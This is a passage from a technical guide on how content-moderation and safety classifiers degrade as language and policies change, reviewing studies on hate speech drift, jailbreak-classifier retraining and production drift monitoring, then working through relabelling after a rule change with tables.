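The performance drops are real, but old training data did not cause all of them. Justen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same number of comments from the whole period, including the test months. Its F1 fell too, from 0.693 to 0.572. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.04 to 0.10, which is a better estimate of the damage from outdated data than the full drop of 0.18. (It may be a slight underestimate, because only a third of the second classifier's training data came from the test period.)

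The content of the comments changed during those months as the coronavirus pandemic began, and "corona" became one of the most frequent new words. But the labels were moderators' decisions to publish or reject a comment, so stricter moderators would also have made both classifiers look worse. Relabelling a fixed set of comments could have distinguished the change in content from a change in moderation.

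Ushio and Camacho-Collados tried to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of having more hateful tweets, which were less common in the earlier training data than in the mixed data. When they removed examples from the mixed set to give both sets the same share of hateful tweets, the average relative gain from newer data fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. The mixed set's smaller size may explain part of that change. Many of the remaining errors concerned an Australian cooking show that was on air at the time. All ten models had been trained on general text from the test period before they were trained on the task, but this did not prevent the drop in performance. A team therefore can't assume that a newer language model will make up for old safety labels.

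The drop in performance over ten days on this dataset is a poor guide to how quickly classifiers usually go out of date, because missing context about one television show might matter little in other data. Still, *HALTT* (2026), which builds a lexicon of how hateful words have changed meaning over more than a century, describes sharp drops over time as a consistent finding.

Piet and colleagues kept a jailbreak classifier up to date without any human labels after the first month. Each week the classifier labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on those labels. With 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt.

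This works only if the attacks change slowly enough for the classifier to recognise most of the new ones, and it missed some completely different ones. The researchers also used popularity on a website to simulate when many of the jailbreaks appeared. Most importantly for label quality, they assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. If the company changed its rule, a classifier trained on its own labels would keep applying the old rule.

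### When harm becomes rarer instead of harder to recognise

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most were prompted without any training on earlier posts from the dataset. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer insults.

Judging by the published scores, GPT-4o's F1, by contrast, seems to have fallen mainly because hateful posts became rarer. One small model apparently labelled every post "not hateful", so its score for each year depends only on the share of posts that were hateful. Its scores imply that this share fell from about 50% to 29%. At those rates, GPT-4o's own scores imply that its recall stayed at about 81% while its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Even if both had stayed the same, the drop in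 hateful posts would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64. A team that saw only the F1 scores might have paid for new training labels when it needed to reconsider its threshold.

In another experiment, they tested the effect of new wording alone, using 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In each pair, a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling" replaced an older expression with the same meaning. Both sentences should get the same label, but GPT-4o labelled them differently in 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%.

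Fixed benchmarks would not have identified the most robust models. The models' rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks correlated slightly negatively with their rankings across the years (−0.15 to −0.28), although with so few models the true correlations could all be zero.

### Drift monitoring in production

Human labelling can be slow to catch up with new slang and coded hate speech, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated much of this work for a classifier that screens chatbot conversations.

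The system looks for new kinds of harm by comparing each live conversation with the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are further from these examples than 99% of training examples are from their own neighbours, then groups them by similarity. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, people decide whether it shows a new harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or nothing in particular. Customers also report problems. For example, a bank noticed that the classifier had let through requests for help with gambling.

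After people confirm a problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples and check their labels. For a new topic, the harmless examples, such as a request for advice on discouraging gambling, stay close to the harmful ones because the classifier might otherwise learn to block the whole subject. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on these and all the examples kept from earlier rounds.

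The new version goes live only if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new problem and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new problems; the exception involved a language in which the models wrote poor examples. On gambling, F1 rose from 52 to 99. Over six updates, scores on six general benchmarks rose slightly or stayed about the same.

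These results are much better than OpenAI's with noisy synthetic data, probably because Sangfor's system checks every example and aims it at a known weakness. But people judge the problem, not the individual labels, so a misunderstanding that the language models share could go undetected. Keeping all the old examples also suits a company that only adds to the harms it blocks. If it started allowing something it used to block, the old labels would contradict the new ones.

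Important changes can also appear in content that looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues compared their system with one that updates itself when prompts look abnormal. The comparison system never reacted to two new categories of misinformation because the messages were written in ordinary language. Sangfor's search could also miss a new meaning of a familiar word if the surrounding text resembles old training examples.

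*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* describes two separate checks. Each time experts add items to the gold set, the company checks how well its labelling model does on the new items. A drop suggests that content has changed in ways the model cannot handle. The company also reruns the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the gold set. Because the content and the rule have not changed, a different score points to a technical fault, such as a software bug. When people label the fixed set, a different score shows that their standards have changed.

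### A rule change from start to finish

The team with 100,000 labelled messages now adopts rule 2, the new rule from the first table. It counts every threat to damage someone's property as violence, even if nobody could get hurt, but excludes threats that are part of a game. The message about the truck stays harmful. "I'm going to key his car" becomes harmful, and "I'm torching your truck next round" becomes acceptable.

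Experts begin with the gold set, as they do at Pinterest. They relabel it under rule 2 and compare the new labels with the old ones.

| | Rule 2: harmful | Rule 2: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Rule 1: acceptable | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 230 | 270 | 500 |

The new rule appears to change 70 of the 500 labels, or 14%, but some of these may be cases where an expert changed their mind. To estimate how many, the experts can also relabel 100 of the items under rule 1. If three of those labels change, about 15 of the 500 would probably have changed without the new rule. The team should still read all 70 changes, because an unintended change may mean that the rule needs rewording before annotators see it.

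Next, the team looks for affected messages in the full dataset. It can search for words about damage and games, or ask a language model to apply both rules and flag any message on which they differ. Suppose this finds 4,000 candidates. The team should also relabel a random 1,000 of the other 96,000. If two of those labels change because of the rule, the search missed roughly 190 messages, though the true number could be from about 20 to 690.

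The team then revises the examples in the instructions. The example about keying a car moves from "acceptable" to "harmful", and a new example covers games. "He said he'd key my car" remains acceptable as a reported threat. The team needs to check every example, because an old one that contradicts the new rule will confuse annotators more than a missing one.

Annotators practise on the new examples, discuss hard cases in a calibration session, and take a test based on the new gold labels. The team should score the 70 changed items separately, because an annotator who applies the old rule perfectly will match 430 of the 500 labels (86%) while getting every changed item wrong. If all the annotators agree with one another but miss the same changed items, they are probably still applying the old rule, and the whole group needs more training.

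Once annotators pass, they relabel the 4,000 candidates without seeing the old labels. If the team can't relabel them all, it should leave the rest out of the training set, because a missing example does less damage than one labelled under the old rule.

When a rule changes, the old labels stay in the database. Each label needs a record of the rule version, the date, the annotator and what the annotator saw on the screen. Pinterest ties every label to a policy version that nobody can edit afterwards, and it also publishes each gold set as a fixed version. With these records, a team can reproduce an old result, explain a past decision to a user who appeals, or return to the earlier rule. A team that publishes prevalence figures should also label one sample of traffic under both the old and new rules.

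Finally, the team trains a new classifier and compares it with the old one on a separate test set. Suppose the test set has 1,000 messages, split among the four groups in the same proportions as the gold set.

| Messages in the test set | Number | Old classifier flags | New classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both rules | 360 | 324 | 324 |
| Harmful only under rule 1 | 40 | 36 | 6 |
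| Harmful only under rule 2 | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| Acceptable under both rules | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| **F1 with rule 1 labels** | | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| **F1 with rule 2 labels** | | 0.77 | 0.90 |

When scored against the old labels, the new classifier looks much worse than the old one. Comparing each classifier's score under its own rule (0.91 and 0.90) would suggest that retraining achieved nothing. Only the last row is relevant to the team's question, and the new classifier is clearly better in that row.

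Pinterest tests everyone against the new labels alone, reasoning that anyone who gets worse at the unchanged parts of the policy will score lower overall. But large gains on the changed messages could hide such a loss. Here the first and last groups show that the new classifier does exactly as well as the old one on messages the rule did not affect.

The test set contains far more harm than live traffic, so the team still has to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of recent messages. More content counts as harmful under rule 2, so the old threshold may no longer give the balance of missed threats and false alarms the team wants.
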